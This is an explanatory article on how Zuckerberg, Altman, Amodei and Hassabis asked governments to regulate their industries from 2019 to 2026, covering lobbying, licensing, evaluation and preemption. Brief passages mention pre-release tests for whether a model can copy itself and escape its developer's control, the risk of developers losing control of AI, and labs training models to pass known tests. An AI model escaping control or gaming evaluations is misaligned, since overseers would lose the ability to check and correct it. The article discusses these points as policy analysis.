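# Tech CEOs asking to be regulated, from Zuckerberg to Altman

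## What did Zuckerberg ask for in 2019 and 2020, and what did Facebook do next?

Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), publicly asked governments for new internet rules in 2019 and 2020, and the heads of leading artificial intelligence companies have similarly asked for regulation of their own industry since 2023. Critics often describe such requests as attempts at regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a body of rules comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The firms that stand to gain are usually incumbents (firms already established in a market) rather than newcomers or small rivals. Some of the proposals also involve preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so that a company answers to one set of rules instead of many.

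### The op-ed of March 2019

Facebook was in trouble over privacy and violent content when Zuckerberg made his request. A year earlier, the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Quartz reported in March 2018 that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating whether Facebook had broken a 2011 consent decree by letting a third party harvest such data, and the case was still open a year later. Then, on 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 50 people by the count at the time, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. According to company figures cited in DW's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for internet regulation* (2019), the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down, and Facebook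 then removed 1.5 million versions of it within 24 hours.

On 30 March, two weeks after the shooting, the Washington Post published Zuckerberg's (2019) *The Internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas*, which asked governments and regulators to play "a more active role". The Los Angeles Times carried the full text. The four areas were harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability. Facebook had run into problems in all of them, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg calls for more government regulation of internet*.

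Zuckerberg suggested that third-party bodies set standards for the spread of harmful content and measure companies against them. Regulation, he wrote, could set baselines for what is prohibited and require companies to build systems that keep harmful posts to a minimum. He also wanted every major internet service to publish figures on its removals each quarter. He said Facebook already published transparency reports and was creating an independent body to hear appeals against its decisions. Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, replied on Twitter that handing decisions about content to the government would violate the First Amendment.

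He also wanted election laws to set common standards for verifying who is a political actor. Existing laws mostly covered candidates and election periods, but the interference Facebook had seen often concerned divisive issues and went on all year. He again described Facebook as ahead of the law, since it required advertisers in many countries to verify their identity before buying political ads and kept a searchable archive showing who had paid for each ad and who had seen it.

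The privacy request was the most far-reaching. Zuckerberg asked more countries to adopt rules like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, with sanctions for companies that make mistakes. He wanted the rules to let companies use information for safety and to provide services, without requiring them to store data locally. Of the four areas, this was the only one where he did not claim that Facebook already did what he was asking for. He wanted "a common global framework" in place of regulation that varies "by country and state". Within the United States, a uniform rule would need preemption, a word he did not use, to override state laws such as the privacy act California passed in 2018.

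Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, granted that one predictable set of rules would save businesses a lot of work, but doubted that it was possible. The GDPR lets people demand the deletion of some accurate information about themselves, which US free-speech law would not allow, so one side would have to give way. Meyer also recalled that Facebook had quietly lobbied against the GDPR a few years earlier, calling it "overly restrictive".

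Data portability means that users can move their data from one service to another. Zuckerberg wanted regulation to guarantee it and to settle who is responsible for protecting information in transit. He also wanted a common transfer format, and cited the open-source Data Transfer Project, which Facebook supported. Facebook users could already download an archive of their data, but he conceded that real portability should work more like signing into an app with a Facebook account.

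On content and elections, the rules Zuckerberg proposed were close to what Facebook was already doing or building. They would have required less change from Facebook than they seemed to, and critics soon read the requests as self-interested. The rules could still be good ones, since a regulator looking for a workable standard would naturally start from what the largest platform could already do.

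### The 2020 article, the white paper and Brussels

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in *Big Tech Needs More Regulation*, published in the Financial Times on 16 February 2020, the day before he met EU officials in Brussels. The EU was then preparing legislation on AI, "gate-keeping" platforms and liability for users' posts, according to Fortune (2020). Zuckerberg repeated the four requests and added that Facebook was considering opening its moderation systems to external audit. In the line people quote most often, he conceded that "good regulation may hurt Facebook's business in the near term", but he said it would be better for everyone, including Facebook, over the long term.

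In the same article, Zuckerberg warned that regulation can "inadvertently advantage larger companies". He was writing about small businesses that cannot do sophisticated data analysis and marketing themselves and rely on companies like Facebook for it, not about Facebook's own rivals. If rules made it harder for these businesses to share data and use those tools, larger companies that can do the work themselves would gain. He may well be right, but this is an argument against strict limits on data sharing, and Facebook's advertising business depended on data sharing.

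The next day, Facebook published its white paper on content, *Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020). It described three approaches open to governments outside the United States: they could require companies to maintain certain systems and procedures, set them performance targets, or order them to remove defined kinds of speech, even if legal. Bickert, the company's vice president for content policy, preferred systems and procedures. At a minimum, companies would publish their standards, let people report violations, respond to each report with a decision, and notify users whose posts they removed. Bickert also wrote that these duties should take account of a company's size and reach, so that they would not become a barrier to new competitors.

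Bickert argued that targets create the wrong incentives. Suppose a law orders companies to remove all hate speech within 24 hours of upload. A company then has a strong reason to ignore older posts, because finding them can only worsen its record. Bickert gave the example of a tool Facebook's engineers built, which found terrorist propaganda that had been on the site for years. Removing it considerably raised the company's average removal time, so a penalty for slow removal would have given Facebook a reason not to build the tool. This is a good argument, but it also moved the company some way from the op-ed, in which Zuckerberg was open to regulation that set baselines for prohibited content. By 2020 Facebook preferred rules that governed how a platform makes its decisions but left most of those decisions to the platform.

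Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, rejected the paper within hours. "It's not enough," he told journalists after meeting Zuckerberg, Reuters (2020) reported. He complained that Facebook had not mentioned its market dominance or spelled out its responsibilities. "It's not for us to adapt to this company," he said; Facebook would have to adapt to Europe. He also threatened stricter and possibly binding rules if platforms did not act against illegal content, according to DW's *EU threatens tough hate-speech rules after Facebook meeting* (2020). Věra Jourová, another commissioner, thought Zuckerberg was coming round to the European approach, Euronews (2020) reported, but said that Facebook "cannot push away all the responsibility". When Breton debated Zuckerberg online that May, he still said that "if we cannot find a way, we will regulate, of course", as quoted in Bloomberg News'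 *EU Tech Chief Threatens Facebook’s Zuckerberg With Regulation* (2020).

### Lobbying, political ads and privacy

Facebook's spending on federal lobbying grew over the same years. MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, counted $16.8 million for 2019, a substantial amount of it on privacy. In 2020 Facebook spent $19.7 million, more than any other company in the country, according to Statista's *Tech Giants Ramp Up Lobbying In Face of Antitrust Scrutiny*. In 2024 the company, by then renamed Meta, spent $24.4 million, then a company record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025). Meta led the large technology firms again in the last quarter of 2025, spending $6.5 million to Amazon's $4.6 million and Google's $3.4 million, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

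These totals don't show whether Facebook lobbied for or against regulation, because US disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. A Facebook spokesman presented the 2020 spending as support for updated internet rules. Evidence about particular bills is more useful. Moore (2025), in *Meta Spends Record Lobbying Sum Amid TikTok Ban Debate*, credits Meta's lobbying with helping to block new content moderation laws in Congress in 2024.

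The best-documented case is the Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of October 2017. It would have required platforms to keep a public file of political ads and show who paid for them. In March 2018 Zuckerberg said in an interview that most of the bill was good and that Facebook supported it. Congressional aides told Quartz that Facebook's lobbyists had spent the preceding months trying to dissuade senators from advancing it. The lobbyists argued that the company already complied voluntarily with most of the bill, and one aide said Facebook did not want to be responsible for maintaining the public file. The company had also hired a lobbying firm founded by a former chief of staff to Mark Warner, one of the bill's sponsors.

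Two weeks later Zuckerberg endorsed the bill by name (PBS, *Facebook 'moving ahead' with ad regulation before scheduled Congressional testimony this week*, 2018). He endorsed it again in June 2019 and in the Financial Times article. By then Facebook had built its own ad archive, so complying with the bill would have cost it little. Brandabur objected in *Honest Ads Act Might Not Harm Facebook, But What About Everyone Else?* (2019) that smaller competitors could not afford to comply. The reported obstruction therefore came before the op-ed. The later disclosures show that Facebook kept lobbying on the bill, which is consistent with lobbying for it.

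The sequence was similar on privacy. In February 2018 Facebook gave $200,000 to a committee formed to defeat a California ballot initiative that would have given people more control over their data. It withdrew its support for the committee in April, just after Zuckerberg spoke favorably of regulation before Congress, according to NBC News' *Zuckerberg's testimony raises new questions about Facebook's lobbying practices*. The company said it wanted to concentrate on "reasonable privacy measures in California" but didn't say what they were.

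### The Section 230 proposal

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In November 2020, Zuckerberg (2020), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, told the Senate that Congress should update it without preventing new companies from being built. Four months later, Zuckerberg (2021), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, made a specific proposal to the House. Platforms should keep the shield for certain types of unlawful content only if they could demonstrate adequate systems for identifying and removing it, but they would not be liable just because those systems missed a single post. A third party could define "adequate" in proportion to a platform's size, and the definition should leave out encryption and privacy changes.

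The proposal turned the white paper's preference for procedures into a liability rule, and Facebook was well placed to comply. According to the same testimony, the company had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. Axios' *Zuckerberg suggests how to tweak tech's liability shield* (2021) predicted that smaller companies would resist any change, since the largest firms are best able to adapt. Scaling the duty to a company's size would weaken that objection, but how much depends on the standard the third party sets, and Zuckerberg gave no numbers. The Congress that heard the proposal did not enact it.

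### What became law

In the six years after the op-ed, Congress passed neither a general privacy law nor the Honest Ads Act. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, by contrast, requires platforms to publish reports on moderation, explain removals and hear complaints, with lighter duties for small firms. Much of that resembles Bickert's list, though the act adds fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act of the same year requires the largest platforms to offer continuous data portability. When the Commission published drafts of both acts in December 2020, Facebook said they were on the right track and hoped the Digital Markets Act would restrain Apple.

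In 2024 the EU adopted common rules for political ads, roughly the kind of standard Zuckerberg had asked for in 2019. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than follow the rules, which it called unworkable. Meta had already changed course on content moderation. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that he would roll back what he now called "censorship" on Meta's platforms, a decision that AlgorithmWatch's *Statement on Meta’s Announcement to Gut Moderation and Fact-checking* condemned.

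Meta has had more success with a rule that was not among the four requests. In November 2023 its head of safety called for a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval when a child under 16 downloads an app, according to LexisNexis. The duty would fall mainly on Apple and Google, which run the two largest stores. Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025) reported that Meta lobbied for the laws Utah and Louisiana passed that year. It also reported that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition campaigning for such bills, according to three people familiar with the funding. Meta compared an app store to a liquor store that checks customers' IDs, while Apple compared the app store to a mall and Meta to the liquor store.

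A single age check at the app store is simpler for parents than one in every app, and Meta says that 80 per cent of American parents want it, but Google's spokesperson called the bills an effort by Meta "to offload their own responsibilities". The Texas law also burdens Meta, because it puts duties on app developers as well as stores, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*. It requires stores to sort users into four age bands and to link everyone under 18 to a guardian who approves downloads and purchases. The Supreme Court declined to block the law in July 2026, and a federal appeals court was considering it in August, according to Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*.

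Alabama's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Everett (2026) reported in *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* that Meta backed the law from the start and sent its global director of youth safety policy to testify for it. In October 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Apple and Google as members, sued to block the law. Meta was also a member in mid-2025, and had tried and failed to persuade the association not to oppose the bills Meta supports.

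## What did Altman ask for in 2023, and how has OpenAI's position changed?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the most powerful AI models should need a license. Under licensing, a company needs a permit to build or release a product, and the authority can withdraw the permit later. Altman's request went further than Zuckerberg's four, none of which would have let a government keep a Facebook product off the market. It also came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to AI, while Zuckerberg asked for new rules fifteen years after he founded Facebook.

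### The Senate hearing

Several senators said they regretted how little Congress had done about social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Senate Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Altman's written testimony was more cautious than what he said aloud. Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that companies developing the most powerful models should test them before release, both internally and with outsiders, and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should "consider" licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration is much weaker than licensing, because a company has to inform the authority about a model but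 doesn't need its permission. He also wanted a broad group of experts to update the safety standards as the technology changed, and governments to cooperate on licensing across borders, possibly with an international body to oversee it.

Senator John Kennedy got a firmer answer by asking each witness which two or three rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would first create an agency that licensed every project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Second, he would set safety tests that a model has to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Third, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. He did not mention registration. Earlier, Lindsey Graham had compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build, and Altman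 had agreed when Graham asked whether an agency should be able to put a developer out of business.

Who would need the license depended on the threshold. Altman told Jon Ossoff that it would be easiest to set the threshold by the amount of computing power used to train a model, but that he would prefer to set it by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. The first might have covered OpenAI's existing products, because Altman had already told Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. But he told Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, rather than for what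 models could do at the time. By that standard, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would not have needed a license.

Altman asked the senators more than once to spare small companies. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller firms, researchers or open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download and run. When Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said that the pressure "should be on us. It should be on Google", and warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He was in effect asking for a threshold exemption, which frees firms or models below a stated size, cost or capability from a rule. He did not propose exempting small developers from all rules, since a smaller model can still do great harm.

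Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agreed and also warned of regulatory capture. Critics later made that charge against Altman's own proposal. Marcus still wanted an agency too, preferably at Cabinet level. He proposed a safety review before any system reaches 100 million people, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and a monitoring body that could recall products already in use.

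Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead wanted "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people is greatest. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, although she acknowledged that some tools might need a license. She later answered "absolutely" when Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency alongside the existing regulators.

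Hawley doubted the whole idea, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, closed it by recalling industries that favor regulation in general but object to every specific rule. But he thought the willingness to be regulated that he had heard that day was genuine.

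### The proposal for an international inspectorate

Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee AI far more capable than people. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into law. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year.

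The three authors also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and they described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies. So in May 2023 OpenAI was asking for very strict rules on models that nobody had yet built, and for ordinary rules on the models it was selling. This position is coherent if the danger lies mostly in future models, as the authors believed. It also meant that the request would place little burden on OpenAI until those models arrived.

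### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

OpenAI had been lobbying in Europe since 2022, when the EU was drafting its AI Act. The act sorts AI systems by risk and requires transparency, traceability and human oversight for those it calls "high risk". Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in Time magazine, along with details from Commission records, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

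In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on the company that applies a model to a risky task, not on the company that built it. Montgomery told the Senate something similar. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work, arguing that labeling such content was enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also asked that developers be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without first completing a long official assessment. That seems fair, since a developer who finds a dangerous flaw ought to fix it quickly.

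The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment on human-looking content and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high risk. It gave their developers a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's paper contributed, because much larger companies were lobbying for the same thing. The final Act of 2024 added testing and incident-reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. This criterion resembles the threshold Altman described to Ossoff, but the Act does not require a license.

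Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the white paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when lawmakers offered to make them the legal minimum. OpenAI answered that it had commented at policymakers' request, based on its experience with systems like GPT-3, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The timing partly supports OpenAI, which wrote the paper eight months before the Senate hearing, about a model far below any threshold Altman had in mind.

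Altman's own remarks are harder to defend. Eight days after the hearing, he told reporters that the draft Act would be "overregulating". The Financial Times quoted him as saying that if OpenAI could not comply, "we will cease operations" in Europe. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*.

### California's SB 1047

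A 2024 bill in California, OpenAI's home state, was a better test of what Altman had told the Senate, because it covered only very large models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to take "reasonable care" that it did not cause a catastrophe, and to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. Companies that failed to comply could face lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The original bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee safety. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) Legislators removed the division after the industry objected, as Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reported. The amended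 bill was milder than what Altman had proposed to Kennedy, since it contained no license and no new agency.

OpenAI still opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. He said OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the provisions, but that the federal government should handle the national security and competitiveness questions raised by frontier models, and that one set of federal policies would be better than "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's main complaint seems to have been about which government should act.

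William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who had left OpenAI, answered with their own letter. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They pointed out that developers, including OpenAI, had already accepted most of the bill's duties in voluntary commitments. They also thought the talk of an exodus was contrived, since the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he was disappointed but not surprised, and called the company's stance "in some sense" a betrayal of its 2022 plan. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization" and referred to Kwon's letter.

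OpenAI's preference for federal rules predated 2024. Altman had taken his request to Congress, and at the hearing Marcus had warned of the cost of different rules in Missouri and California. But in August 2024 Congress was not close to passing any comparable law, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### The turn of 2025

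In March 2025 OpenAI asked outright for federal preemption of state AI laws. The Trump administration had invited proposals for a national AI plan, and OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership in which companies would share their knowledge, and some access to their models, with the federal government. In return, they would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American developers while China was catching up. Kwon had earlier asked for federal rules to replace state ones, but this proposal offered only voluntary cooperation.

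Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. He said he wanted sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". When the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous", although he had asked for a form of prior approval two years earlier.

Altman had given a version of this reason in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American industry down and let China or somebody else make faster progress. By 2025 this worry outweighed the others. The technology had also changed. Altman had told Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By his own earlier reasoning, the case for a license should have grown stronger. Critics saw the testimony as a plain reversal,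 and on approval before release it is difficult to read it any other way.

Preemption without a federal standard then failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, California passed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026.

### The blueprint of June 2026

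These three laws became the basis of OpenAI's next proposal. In a July 2026 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, credited California with the core disclosure rules, which require developers of frontier models to assess severe risks, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York adopted the same approach, and Illinois added independent audits. OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024 that a state was the wrong place to regulate frontier models, but Lehane now welcomed state laws, provided that they matched one another, because together they could create a national standard before Congress did. He warned against additions that would make state laws inconsistent again, and against states taking on highly technical reviews that he thought federal experts should handle.

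OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asked Congress to put what these laws have in common into a federal law and build on it. Developers would have to secure their unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers, and the large ones would undergo an independent audit every year. They would face "enforceable consequences" if they failed to meet their obligations, and the law should not shield them from all liability. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, but states could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting young people.

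The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by it before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes. It could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

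Of the three things Altman asked for in his answer to Kennedy, OpenAI has kept the independent audits almost unchanged, weakened the tests, and dropped the license. A model would now have to undergo the tests but not pass them. A public record of the evaluator's advice would still put some pressure on a company that ignored it, though how much is uncertain. The pressure would probably be weakest when a competitor was about to release something better.

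OpenAI defended this design by arguing that a new institution needs time to build competence before it takes on more duties, and that a strong system should draw on many sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wanted to protect iterative deployment, its term for releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. Altman had praised the same practice at the 2023 hearing, so this does not explain why he also wanted a license then. OpenAI said the country needed binding federal rules after all because of growing risks from cyberattacks and biological misuse, and early signs of AI speeding up its own development.

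Leufer's 2023 complaint applies only partly to the blueprint, since OpenAI was now asking for legal duties where it had once pointed to its own policies. But while the company wrote that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", it would still let the developer make the most important decision, whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI would also have Congress preempt the states once the federal framework is "in place", while the mandatory evaluations would start only when CAISI is ready. If "in place" means only that Congress has passed the law, states would lose their powers before the federal evaluator could use its own.

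Altman soon added an international proposal in the Financial Times, after the heads of the leading AI companies had discussed common standards at the G7 summit. Lehane quoted him as calling for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". In 2023 he and his co-founders had wanted an international authority with powers to inspect and restrict. In the new proposal, the incentive to comply is access to American AI. That might persuade countries without their own frontier developers, but it gives the United States little reason to restrain itself.

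The table sets OpenAI's main requests side by side.

| Date | Request | Who would be bound | Could a regulator stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023, written testimony | Licensing or registration, with flexible standards | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Yes with licensing; registration alone would not be enough |
| May 2023, answer to Kennedy | Licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits | Developers above a capability threshold | Yes |
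| May 2023, after the hearing | International inspectorate like the IAEA | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power | It could restrict deployment |
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal partnership and relief from state laws | Companies that chose to take part | No |
| May 2025 | Regulation that "does not slow us down" | AI companies, under federal rules | No; Altman called prior approval "disastrous" |
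| June 2026 | National standard, mandatory evaluation and preemption | Developers of frontier models | No; CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Mid-2026 | US-led international forum | Countries and companies that join | The lever Altman named was access to the technology |

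## What did AI company heads ask for in 2026, and who opposed them?

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would let a developer release a model against the advice of a federal evaluator. The heads of two rival companies asked for stricter rules that summer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wanted an industry-funded body whose tests every frontier model would eventually have to pass. Zuckerberg opposed holding up releases, except in some cases. By December the White House had settled for voluntary commitments.

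### Amodei and the power to block a release

Anthropic had previously asked for much less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, including the recent ones in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei thought this was no longer enough after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could have an unsafe model's release "blocked or reversed".

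The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers four risks: AI helping people make biological weapons, AI carrying out cyberattacks, developers losing control of AI, and AI automating research in ways that worsen the other three. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

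The revenue and spending thresholds exempt smaller companies, so a start-up could train a model above the computing limit without having to meet any of the requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may need less computing power in future, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. But a small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt unless the financial thresholds changed too.

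In the essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Under the framework, developers would do more of the work themselves. They would run their own tests, publish the results and issue a report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and would publish a review of the report. Companies might pick whichever evaluator asks the least of them, so Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

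Anthropic set out a range of options for the power to block. An agency could act if a company had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, or bar the company from releasing further covered models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. They could also start with lighter powers.

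A developer could release a model unless the agency found one of the listed faults, so this differs from the license that Altman described to the Senate in 2023. If legislators also adopted the limit on the agency's own judgment, the agency could not act against a model it thought was dangerous if the company and a competent, independent evaluator both disagreed.

Anthropic also set stricter conditions for preemption than OpenAI did. It said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the specific functions that law covered. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

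### Hassabis and the standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis called for the United States to create a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded self-regulatory organization that sets and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. He wrote that industry should probably provide most of the AI body's funding too, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. He wanted its board to include independent experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that independent members should hold a majority and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

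At first, companies would voluntarily give the body their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", they could quickly become mandatory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. That requirement would amount to licensing and would be stricter than Amodei's plan. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were ready. Companies that wanted to avoid the mandatory stage would have a reason to keep finding fault with them.

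The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Models below that level, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A small company that reached the frontier would have to take part, whereas the financial condition in Anthropic's proposal might exempt it. Hassabis also wanted the rules to cover foreign models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that posts its model online.

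The laboratories would help design the tests at first. Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own secret tests later, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the dangers became serious enough.

Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as part of SpaceX, publicly praised the proposal, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Musk's support apparently did not last.

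### Zuckerberg's alternative

On 10 August, Zuckerberg argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the main danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, is that a few institutions might control it. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer: a person who alone had one could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applied the same reasoning to hacking, saying that widely available AI would help defenders repair their systems.

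This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because people cannot protect their bodies as quickly as they can patch software. Zuckerberg answered that such attacks have been rare even though people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades. He wanted laboratories to keep reducing the risk and governments to control the physical materials. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but the adjustment would come very late if the first example were an epidemic.

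He objected to reviews before release mostly because of competition. AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, he wrote, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk. He opposed "a rigid process and review timeline" for every model, but not all delays. He conceded that if American laboratories were further ahead, taking more time over new risks might lead to safer solutions.

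Instead, he wanted laboratories to share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, with the government. They would also send engineers to help the government find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model came out. This useful idea could give officials access earlier than a 30-day review would. But an unfinished model may lack abilities and safeguards of the final one, and the government would have no say over the release.

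Zuckerberg proposed that each AI company's own board judge the safety of its models. Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria and review whether each model met them, and he encouraged other laboratories to do something similar. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. The arrangement puts some limit on a chief executive, but Zuckerberg controls Meta, as he acknowledged, and has enough votes to replace directors who displease him. In 2019, he had wanted outside bodies to judge how companies handled harmful content.

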